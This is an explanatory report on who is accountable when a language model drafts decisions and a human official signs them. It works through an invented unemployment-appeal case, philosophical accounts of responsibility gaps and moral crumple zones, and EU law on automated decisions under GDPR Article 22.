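# Accountability When an AI Model Drafts and a Person Applies the Rule and Signs

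## How the arrangement works and what accountability means in it

Many public offices, insurers and courts decide individual cases by applying a written test to a file. An official reads the evidence, compares it with the test, grants or refuses the request, and signs a document that gives the reasons. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of the reading and writing, and a growing number of offices let them do so while an official still signs the decision. Nevada's unemployment appeals office and the UK Home Office's asylum service, for example, have both adopted such tools.

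The decision-maker is the person with authority to apply the test to a case and sign the result. A draft is any text that a model produces for the decision-maker to use, from a half-page summary to a complete ruling. Sign-off is when the decision-maker adopts a result as their own. The decision record is what the office keeps about the case: the evidence, the test, the findings, the reasons, the name of the person who decided and, ideally, what the model contributed. Nobody can tell from the signature alone whether the decision-maker worked out the reasons, checked them or skimmed them.

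### One case, from file to appeal

In an invented case, a warehouse dismisses a worker for using a phone on the loading floor. In the worker's state, also invented, the agency refuses unemployment benefit to anyone dismissed for wilfully breaking a rule they knew. The agency turns down the claim, the worker appeals, and the file goes to a referee, the official who holds the hearing and decides the appeal.

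The referee starts by gathering evidence. A model may transcribe the hearing, sort the exhibits and list documents that seem to be missing. The referee decides whom to question, what to ask and when to stop, and much depends on those decisions. When a worker denies knowing the employer's rule, *Misconduct MC 485*, guidance from California's Employment Development Department (EDD), has adjudicators ask how the employer told employees about the rule and whether this worker can reasonably be said to have received or known of the text. Adjudicators must also let the worker rebut their conclusions.

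Then somebody has to summarise the facts from the hearing, which models are comparatively good at. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested that year's language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. It reported that they were highly reliable at summarising factual background and spotting missing formal requirements, but that their accuracy in legal reasoning stayed below 40 per cent. When the worker and the manager tell different stories, the referee still decides whom to believe, and can only do so if the summary includes both accounts.

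Finding the rule is mostly search. A model may return the statute, the regulation under it and earlier rulings on similar dismissals, and the referee decides which text governs. Small differences in wording matter. The invented state requires that the worker knew the rule, while California EDD applies a regulation that requires only that the worker "knew or should have known" it.

Once the referee has the facts and the rule, they go through the elements, which are the separate conditions that must all hold for the outcome to follow. The four elements here are that the worker knew the rule, the worker broke it, the breach was wilful, and the employer dismissed the worker for it. A model may set out the evidence beside each element. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built along these lines for Colorado's unemployment law. One step lists the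 requirements, the next marks each one "satisfied", with the supporting passage, or "unaddressed", and a third reviews the marks before the system may reach any outcome. In an office where a person decides, that person still judges whether the evidence establishes each element.

After that the outcome is close to mechanical. If all four elements are established, the claim fails, and if only three are, the claimant gets benefits. A model may recommend either outcome, but the referee chooses, and can also go back for more evidence. Commercial systems of late 2025 were bad at recognising when more evidence was needed. Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on Colorado law and withheld critical facts from more than half of them. Four systems, each given the statutes and official guidance, got 84 to 90 per cent of the complete cases right. They averaged 15 per cent on the incomplete ones, because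 they mostly answered yes or no when the right answer was that the facts given did not settle the question. The researchers made these gaps by deleting facts from tidy scenarios, and real files are messier, so the figure is a poor guide to error rates in a working office. It does show a kind of error that a reader of fluent drafts should expect.

The reasons and the signature come last. A model may write the whole text, but only the referee may sign it. The New Zealand Government's guidance for public servants, *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, requires people to "understand, check and agree with" the outputs as a condition of use, but does not specify at which step.

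The office then files the record, and other people may examine it. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011), a case file for quality review includes at least the determination under appeal, the appeal, the notice of hearing, the recording, the exhibits and the hearing officer's decision. The list does not include a model's draft. The department gives the handbook's expiration date as "Continuing". Reviewers listen to the recording, read the decision and score up to 31 criteria, including whether substantial evidence supports the findings and whether the reasoning is logical. A hearing that scores below 85 per cent fails. A separate department manual, *ET Handbook 301* (2012), covers the agency's first determinations, from fact-finding to the written result.

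A model could help a reviewer find the relevant minute of a recording, but a person still judges the referee. The losing party can also appeal. In Oregon, either side may take the agency's decision to an administrative law judge and then to the Oregon Employment Appeals Board. The governor appoints the board's three members, who act independently of the agency. In Pennsylvania, a case can reach the Commonwealth Court, which checks for substantial evidence, errors of law and breaches of constitutional rights.

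### Four positions for the model

Offices differ in how much of this sequence they hand over, and the referee's job changes with it.

| Position of the model | What the referee receives | What the referee still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | A page of facts from the hearing and exhibits | The rule, the findings, the outcome and the reasons |
| Rule-finder | The text of the test, perhaps with earlier rulings | The facts, and whether they meet the test |
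| Recommender | "Refuse" or "allow", perhaps with short grounds | Whether the evidence and the rule support that outcome |
| Drafter of the whole ruling | Findings, reasons and outcome, ready to sign | Whether each sentence is true and each step follows |
| None (full automation) | Nothing: the system issues the decision | Nothing before the decision takes effect |

The last row describes a different arrangement, which Michigan's automated unemployment system used in 2015. Afane and colleagues recount that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. Nobody had signed those decisions, so claimants had no official to ask for reasons. Colorado's labour department, by contrast, has piloted tools meant to help its adjudicators while leaving the judgement to them.

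The upper rows overlap, because a summary that omits the worker's denial can settle a case as surely as a recommendation to refuse. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", covers all of them without distinguishing them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, described the many roles this human might play and urged regulators to choose among them deliberately. But Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that writers still routinely invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

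Formal authority to override the model may not be enough either. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that people must be able to use that authority under real time pressure. People tend to accept a machine's output unchecked, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

### Clear elements and open standards

How much a signer can check depends on the test as well as on the model. In this report, a rule is a written test whose elements must hold for an outcome to follow, such as a statute, policy, set of criteria, or checklist. Legal theorists use the word more narrowly and contrast rules with standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a 65-mile-an-hour speed limit, which a driver breaks only by exceeding 65, whatever the other circumstances. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*,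 distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody applies it to what they did.

When a rule has clear elements, a person can check the draft line by line. For each sentence, the checker finds the element it concerns and sees whether the evidence supports the sentence. Sometimes a computer can do this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) translated parts of the UK's naturalisation rules into formal constraints, which a program can evaluate exactly, and compared language models' answers with the program's results. This comparison is meaningful only because each question has a fixed right answer. Every model tested scored 100 per cent on the "Life in the UK" requirement. The leading models also scored 100 per cent on the English-language requirement, while the small GPT-5-nano scored 48.8 per cent.

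An open standard has no such answer. Afane and colleagues describe a worker who quit after the employer cut the hourly rate from 35 to 25 dollars, in a district where the job usually paid 32 to 38. The worker's claim depends on whether the cut was "unreasonable". To decide that, the adjudicator must consider whether it hit one person or everybody in the same class, the state of the economy, the employer's finances and whether similar workers accepted it. A checker can confirm that a draft discusses every factor, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a structural check that all the required factors appear in the right order, with valid steps between them. This check does not establish whether the draft gave the factors the right weight. The paper follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called the uncertain edge of a legal term its penumbra and held that judges must exercise discretion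 there.

Discretion is the part of a decision that the rule leaves to the decision-maker's judgement. A draft can settle that part before the decision-maker considers it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this point about contested words, such as "vehicle" in a ban on vehicles in a park, which may or may not cover an ambulance. A model that presents one reading as if it were an empirical fact sidelines the rival readings at the centre of the dispute.

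Actual tests for misconduct mix the two kinds. Under California's regulation, the employer's rule must be reasonable, and the worker must have known of it or had reason to. The breach must be material and wilful or wanton, and it must substantially harm the employer or be likely to. In one of California EDD's examples, a janitor who had already been warned about lateness was 10 to 15 yards from his work station when the seven o'clock whistle blew. The appeals board allowed him benefits because nothing showed that his lateness had interfered with the employer's operations. Any clerk could establish when the whistle blew, but deciding whether the breach was material took judgement. If a draft included the words "the breach was material", a hurried reader would have no sign that judgement was needed.

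### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be, for example, a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. This definition is narrow enough for an observer to test, whereas in everyday speech people use "accountable" for almost any good quality in an official.

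In the unemployment case, the referee is an actor and the appeals board is a forum. The ruling is the referee's account, the board questions it on appeal, and reversal is one possible consequence. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that anyone suffer a penalty, because without that possibility an official is merely supplying information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency, because openness may give a forum material but does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it. An agency that published its model's name, instructions and error rates would be more transparent, but its referees would be no more accountable until somebody with standing questioned them.

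Accountability is distinct from causal responsibility, answerability and liability. Causal responsibility means having helped to bring a result about, so even a power cut can be causally responsible. Answerability is the ability to give one's own reasons when asked. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places it at the first step of the accountability relation, where the actor explains and justifies their conduct. Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost or penalty of a wrong decision, and it can fall on an employer or insurer who had no part in the reasoning. Chaturvedi and colleagues criticise writers on AI for treating accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability, and describe liability without accountability as "punishment without proof".

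### The dismissed worker

In the invented warehouse case, the manager testifies at the hearing that the company emailed its phone policy to all staff. Nobody asks the worker about the email, and the transcript contains nothing else on the subject. The model's draft includes the sentence "The claimant acknowledged the policy" and concludes that the worker knew the rule and wilfully broke it. The referee, who held the hearing three weeks earlier and has heard forty cases since, reads the draft, finds it sensible and signs.

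Formally, the referee found the first element, that the worker knew the rule, because signing off makes every finding in the text the referee's own. But the finding began as a phrase that a model generated and no testimony supports. No person asked whether the worker had seen an emailed policy and concluded that they had.

Whether the refusal is also wrong depends on the state's law. In the invented state, an email does not by itself prove knowledge, and the referee should have asked more. In California, the same facts might justify refusal, because a rule counts as known if the employer disseminated it generally to all employees, and a worker who had a written copy cannot claim not to have read it. Pennsylvania's standard is worded differently in two official sources. The Pennsylvania Office of Unemployment Compensation accepts that the claimant "should have been aware" of the rule, while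 the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2016) said the employer must prove that the employee was aware. So a refusal can be defensible even when a sentence in its reasons is false, but the worker would still have a grievance, because they would have to appeal against untrue reasons.

It is harder to settle who reasoned, because three different referees would have produced the same document. The step from "acknowledged" to "knew" is sound, so a referee who followed it and agreed did reason, but from a false premise. A referee who remembered the testimony but missed the word made an ordinary oversight. A referee who glanced at the outcome and signed did not reason about the point.

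It is clear that the referee or the agency has the duty to explain. Bovens's actors are people and organisations, so the board cannot summon the model. If the board asks what evidence the referee had that the worker knew the rule, the referee can cite the draft, which is not evidence, or search the recording for a ground that played no part in the decision. Accountability exists, since there is a forum, a duty to explain and possible consequences, but answerability has failed because the referee has no reasons of their own to give. Liability may lie elsewhere again, since the agency pays the withheld benefit if the appeal succeeds, whoever made the mistake.

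Chaturvedi and colleagues count four groups behind any deployed model: the provider that trains it, the integrator that builds the tool around it, the deployer that puts it into a workflow, and the people who oversee it. Bovens calls the difficulty of identifying who is to blame among so many people the problem of many hands, and he lists four ways in which forums deal with it. They can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what that individual did. He thinks the last is the most morally adequate, but the dismissed worker's file lacks the information needed to apply it. A reviewer with the handbook's six documents could play the recording, compare it with the ruling and catch the false sentence, but could not know that a model had written it.

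## Who is responsible when a person signs reasoning a model wrote

Suppose the appeals board reverses the warehouse ruling, and the worker wants to know who is to blame for its false sentence. Writers on technology and law have defended four answers: the referee who signed; the referee, but only in appearance, because other people controlled the work; nobody; and the agency that arranged the work. The main writings behind these answers are about aircraft, self-driving cars and machines that learn, so whether the answers apply to a drafted ruling needs testing.

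In the invented office, the hearing lasted fifty minutes, and the agency allows fifteen minutes for each ruling. Agency staff wrote the template that the model fills in, including the heading "Claimant's acknowledgement of the rule". The referee may edit or reject a draft, but a rejected draft counts against the referee's monthly target.

### The referee, because the referee signed

The case for holding the signer fully responsible has three premises. Only the referee has authority to decide the appeal. Signing is a voluntary act, and everybody involved knows that it means "these are my findings". And whoever adopts a statement is responsible for it, no matter who wrote it. If all three hold, the referee is as responsible for the false sentence as if the referee had typed it.

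People already treat the operators of ordinary machines in much this way. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the traditional practice, in which an operator who runs a machine as its manual prescribes accepts responsibility for what follows, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) suggests a practical reason to have a human in the loop, which is that when an automated system harms people, others can be confident that somebody will bear the consequences and therefore has an incentive to limit mistakes.

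On this view, it makes no difference whether the referee reasoned from the false premise, overlooked the word "acknowledged" or only glanced at the outcome. This helps the worker and the board, who don't have to find out what the referee was thinking. It is also the argument's weakest point, because a referee can have a duty to answer for reasoning they signed without ever having believed it.

A judge who signs an opinion drafted by a clerk is still considered the one who decided the case. Defenders will use this comparison to argue that a person who signs a model's reasoning made the decision, but it depends heavily on the signing being voluntary. A judge can call in the clerk, ask where a sentence came from and send the draft back. The warehouse referee has less freedom to do this, with fifteen minutes and a target to meet.

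### Blame without control

Matthias argues that a person can justly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the particular facts, were able to decide freely and had alternatives to choose from. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician.

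*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person is harmed and the system's reputation is protected.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. One of the pipes involved had been causing problems for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

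Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots contribute to this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

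Sellers of language models draw a similar boundary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that commercial chatbot providers disclose that their systems make mistakes and advise users to check, although the mechanisms users need to check well are virtually absent. If the warehouse agency's tool came with such a warning, the sentence "The claimant acknowledged the policy" would not count as a malfunction, and the only remaining fault would be the referee's failure to notice it.

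Playing the recording would take more than three times as long as the agency allows for the whole ruling. The referee therefore cannot know the facts of every case well enough to be responsible for them, and rejecting a draft has negative consequences. This makes the referee in this office a moral crumple zone. If the same referee had a free afternoon and a link from each finding to the right minute of the recording, signing without checking would have been careless.

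Even a referee with no time to check a ruling is responsible for misrepresentation if they sign it knowing that nobody has checked its findings against the hearing, because the ruling presents those findings as drawn from the hearing. This is one answer to the objection that almost every official could plead overwork, since caseloads were heavy long before language models and an agency that wanted nobody to answer for its rulings would only have to overload its staff. Elish does not claim that operators are blameless either. She grants that actions at the plant led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error and leaves out the designers.

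Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians had no sign of a fault except their patients' pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, and she limits her argument to cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, rather than legal liability. An unemployment ruling doesn't make the news, so pressure on the referee would come from a quality reviewer or the appeals board. Her point about control and blame therefore applies to the warehouse office, but her point about the press mostly doesn't.

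### Nobody

Matthias argues that responsibility requires control. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules by which it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. He concludes that when such a machine causes harm, nobody had enough control to be responsible for it. He calls these cases the responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a business meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The maker could not have foreseen this because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and believed that traditional ideas of responsibility could not settle who was responsible for the harm they cause.

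Matthias considers the remedy that offices now rely on. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he calls it "the trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the program is meant for places that have no expert, and he says the machine would be unnecessary if an expert were always available.

Unemployment offices have an expert beside the machine, and they want the machine because reading a draft is quicker than writing one. This answers Matthias only if checking the draft is also quicker than writing it. A referee can quickly check the date of a dismissal, but checking a claim about what somebody said during fifty minutes of testimony may take as long as the original work. In that case, the agency must either give up the time saved or let the referee sign without the knowledge that responsibility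 requires.

An unpredictable error does not necessarily leave a responsibility gap, because a manager who cannot tell which draft will contain a false finding can still know that some drafts will. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a military commander who consciously deploys an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. With enough knowledge and training, the commander can be culpable for the decision to deploy it.

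They also argue that the responsibility gap is at least four separate gaps, which have different causes and can arise without machine learning. All four appear in the warehouse office.

| Gap | What is missing | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone with the intention, knowledge or control that fair blame requires | The referee lacked time, the template's author never saw the file, and the vendor never saw the template |
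| Moral accountability | A person's ability to explain their own reasons and actions to others | The referee cannot say why they thought the worker knew the rule |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain a decision to a public forum | The agency cannot show the board how the phrase entered the ruling, because nobody kept the draft |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Nobody thought it their job to find out how often drafts contain false findings |

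The agency could narrow most of these with ordinary measures, such as more time per ruling, saved drafts and someone whose job is to count errors. Assigning blame fairly is harder. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest a design condition called tracing. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use must understand what the system can and cannot do, and must be aware of their own role and able to fulfil it. A second condition, tracking, requires the people and machines together to respond to the reasons that matter, which here include the worker's denial. The warehouse office meets neither condition. Naming a responsible person would create a crumple zone if the agency only picked a name for a form, but tracing requires that person to have the necessary knowledge and capacity.

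Other philosophers think that some gaps are harmless. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if people took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as technology allows. The warehouse agency could make the same argument, since tired referees made mistakes before the tool arrived and the appeal corrected this one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care with AI is, and that a purely technical threshold would leave the decision to engineers. Their answer fits the warehouse well, because somebody at the agency chose the fifteen-minute allowance, which has nothing to do with the limits of technology.

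### The agency that arranged the work

The agency bears some responsibility for errors in the signed reasoning because it bought the tool, wrote the template, set the pace and decided what consequences a referee would face for rejecting a draft. Those choices make certain errors likely no matter who the referee is, and whoever can foresee such errors and prevent them with reasonable effort is responsible for them. A referee who catches a false acknowledgement sees one mistake, while only the agency is in a position to notice that the heading in its template prompts the model to supply an acknowledgement in every case.

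Crootof and colleagues describe how agencies and lawmakers tend to fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" (short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They see that an algorithm does something badly and add a person to make up for it, as if the strengths of the two would add up. But the combination has problems of its own. For example, a referee who reads a finished sentence doesn't have to recall what the worker said, as they would when writing from notes.

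The authors would rather have lawmakers regulate the whole system of person and machine. They list nine possible roles for the person, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, adding friction and bearing accountability. The warehouse agency wants its referee to correct errors, but has set up the job so that the referee can do little except bear accountability.

More than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions, according to a count that Crootof and colleagues take from a 2022 article by Ben Green. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) summarise Green's critique of these policies in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. He distinguishes policies that restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. He argues that they generally leave the fundamental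 flaws of controversial government algorithms untouched, while making those algorithms look legitimate and protecting vendors and agencies from accountability. He would move oversight from individuals to institutions. If Green is right, the referee's signature can do harm by drawing attention away from the template.

Holding an agency responsible is difficult because many people contribute to its decisions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980. Software involves still more people. Elish notes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example because programmers and executives had all helped develop it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems move discretion from caseworkers who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that are not politically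 accountable. Whoever wrote the heading "Claimant's acknowledgement of the rule" influenced every ruling that used the template without meeting a claimant.

Particular people made the decisions attributed to "the agency". A manager approved the fifteen-minute allowance and somebody accepted the template, and each can answer for that decision while the referee answers for signing. Critics fairly object to blaming the organisation itself, which has, in a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote, "no soul to blame and no body to kick". Taxpayers would fund any penalty on a public agency, and referees who heard that the agency was responsible might check even less.

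Courts have sometimes divided responsibility even when they could not separate each party's contribution to the harm. Chiodo and colleagues cite British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly disease, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords held that each employer that had materially increased the risk could be liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might handle failures of human-machine systems similarly.

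### How much the person can change

The four answers all depend on how much the referee could do. Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to make that precise, using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. In their version, the program is the whole decision process, including the model, and the oracle is the person. A pause counts as a "real query" only if the process can branch there and at least two different final outputs are still possible. The person can always halt the process, but a halt does not count as an output.

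Arrangements fall into three kinds, according to how many real queries the person answers. In trivial monitoring there are none, so the person can only let the result through or stop it. In an endpoint action there is exactly one, and the person's answer is the output. In an involved interaction there is more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance.

Endpoint actions and involved interactions correspond to two standard ideas in mathematics, many-one reduction and Turing reduction. Let *f* be the person's judgement and *g* the function the office wants to compute. If a program that can consult *f* computes *g*, then *g* is Turing-reducible to *f*. If the program can do this by asking one question at the very end and returning the answer unchanged, then *g* is many-one reducible to *f*. Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, but some Turing reductions are not many-one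 reductions, so a process that can consult the same person repeatedly can solve more problems than one that consults them once. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction has the greatest potential for reliable results, but add that real people are not abstract oracles. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are computationally equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ options, but nobody could choose among more than a million options.

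If the warehouse referee could only sign or reject, the role would be trivial monitoring, because a rejection merely stops the process. A referee who reads a summary and then chooses "allow" or "refuse" performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the referee might ask for the passage where the worker acknowledged the policy, find none, strike out the finding and have the model draft again from the corrected facts. These labels describe what an arrangement permits, so a referee who could rewrite every ruling but never does gets the same label as one who rewrites them all. Chiodo and colleagues concede that it is much harder to show how much a person will be asked to do than to show that a person is present.

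Chiodo and colleagues then sort failures into five categories: the AI components, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Their fullest example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her, partly because Uber had not programmed it to recognise people crossing the road away from a crossing. The safety driver had spent 19 minutes with nothing to do and was looking down. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. Elish adds that Uber's software disabled Volvo's built-in safety features while it was driving. Chiodo and colleagues report that criminal and civil liability nevertheless fell on the driver and none on Uber.

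The warehouse ruling could also go wrong in all five places, though only the referee's name appears on it. The model wrote a false phrase, the agency allowed fifteen minutes, the screen displayed the finding without the testimony, the referee trusted the finding, and a legal deadline for appeals may have kept the queue moving.

For this reason, Chiodo and colleagues warn against using the person in the loop as a scapegoat. They are wary of holding that person solely liable in any of the three arrangements unless malice or serious negligence is proven, and even then they want designers to answer for missing safeguards. In 2025 they knew of no such case in the EU or UK courts. Their exception could cover a referee who has time to read the rulings but signs them unread.

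Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off. The more a person steers the process, the better they can prevent errors, but the harder it becomes to say afterwards who caused one, because each answer from the person changes what the model generates next and each output changes how the person thinks. Their argument rests partly on treating predicting what a computation will do as the same thing as explaining what it did, which is doubtful. Nobody can predict which questions a referee will ask, yet a log of the questions, answers and changed findings could show where the word "acknowledged" came in and who let it stand. They reply that a log may not reveal how much influence each side had. That is a fair point about a long, free-form conversation, but a weaker one about a ruling with four elements and a separate finding on each.

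### Owning an outcome and owning its reasons

Matthias notes that people who call somebody responsible may mean that the person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that the person is a proper target for resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. Usually both are true of the same person, but when someone signs a model's draft, only the second may be. The worker may fairly resent the referee who refused the claim, even though that referee has no beliefs about the email to explain. So a person can be responsible for an outcome without being able to answer for the reasoning, and how much that matters depends on how far the rule determines the outcome.

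Suppose the worker had filed the appeal late, and the rule allowed twenty days without exceptions. According to the draft, the agency mailed its decision on 3 March and the appeal arrived on 27 March, twenty-four days later. The referee looks at the postmark and the date stamp, counts the days and signs. This referee has the same reasons as one who wrote the ruling alone, because the dates and the limit settle the matter. Checking is enough here if the referee compares the facts with the file and does not merely follow the steps. In the original case, a referee checked only a step in the reasoning by agreeing that anyone who acknowledged a policy must have known it.

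Suppose the worker knew the phone rule and admits breaking it, but says their child's school was calling. The referee has to decide whether the breach was wilful. The model's draft gives a page of sensible reasons for finding that it was, but the model could as easily have written a page for the opposite conclusion. The referee reads the draft, agrees with it and signs.

On one view, these are now the referee's reasons. People take reasons from colleagues, textbooks and lawyers, and a reason becomes theirs once they understand it and are prepared to defend it. On the opposing view, reasons belong to a decision-maker only if they helped cause the decision. If a referee would have signed a draft allowing the claim just as readily, then on this view they refused it because the draft they were shown was a refusal, not because of the reasons in it.

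Defenders of the first view can answer that this would disqualify judges too, since a judge might have ruled differently if the losing side had hired a better lawyer. But the judge heard both sides. The deciding factor seems to be whether the person saw the rival answer while they could still choose it, and a single finished draft leaves that answer out. Where the rule leaves discretion, reading the draft and agreeing with it is probably not enough. The referee also needs to have considered allowing the claim before deciding to refuse it.

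Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat the ability to answer for one's reasons as valuable in itself. They follow the legal philosopher John Gardner, who called it "basic responsibility" and saw it as central to being a reflective person in society. In the school-call case, a referee who weighed the call against the rule can tell the worker why the breach still looked wilful, while one who only agreed with the draft can repeat its reasons but would have repeated the opposite ones if the model had written those.

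## When the law treats the decision as made by a person

A referee who signs a draft and can only repeat its reasons may still count in law as the person who decided. Most of the legal tests relevant to drafted decisions depend on whether a person was involved enough for the decision to count as a human one, regardless of whose reasoning the ruling contains.

When no person really made a decision, the legal consequences vary by jurisdiction. In the European Union, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the United Kingdom, it is usually lawful, but the person affected gains rights against it. In California, it will trigger duties for businesses from January 2027, and state law already bars software from refusing certain medical care. An Australian court considered the earlier question of whether a letter from a tax office was a decision at all.

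The warehouse worker's agency is a public body in an invented American state, so none of these laws would govern it. It is still a useful test case if we imagine the same office in Lyon or Leeds, with the same fifteen minutes per ruling.

### A score that was already the decision

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour.

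Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to get around it by having an employee click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines of 2017. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

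The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it decided nothing, because its customers made the decisions about contracts.

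The judges set out three conditions for Article 22. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself, and they treated the second condition as met because a computer had produced the score. For the third, they relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Where a score plays a "determining role" in this way, producing it is already an automated decision.

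The judges asked what usually happened after a low score, not how carefully the bank's staff had read it. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, written by lawyers for Law360, concludes that people at the bank could take part without changing the result because they followed the score so consistently.

The CJEU mainly wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not demand an explanation of the scoring method from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank generally could not explain the method either, because it did not know it. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption permitted the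 scoring.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over decisions its systems had made without a human reviewer. The systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated drivers with low ratings. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the fine was for breaching Article 22 and the GDPR's duty to inform people. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber called the fine disproportionate, said it would appeal, and said it had ended both practices by 2022 and now uses human reviews. The regulator did not decide whether those reviews would satisfy Article 22.

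### Would a drafted ruling count?

SCHUFA concerned a score, so applying it to a page of text takes some inference, but the argument is fairly direct. A model produces the draft without human help, just as a computer produced the score. If the draft recommends refusal and referees then refuse in almost all cases, the draft plays the same determining role as the score. On that reading, the law would treat the decision as already made when the draft reached the referee.

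Three things weaken the comparison. The judges were worried about a gap in accountability between two companies, but an agency that runs its own drafting tool can be held accountable for both the draft and the ruling. A bank clerk who receives only a number has little to check, whereas a referee can compare a ruling's findings with the evidence. The referee in the warehouse case also held the hearing, so a person had taken part before the model wrote anything.

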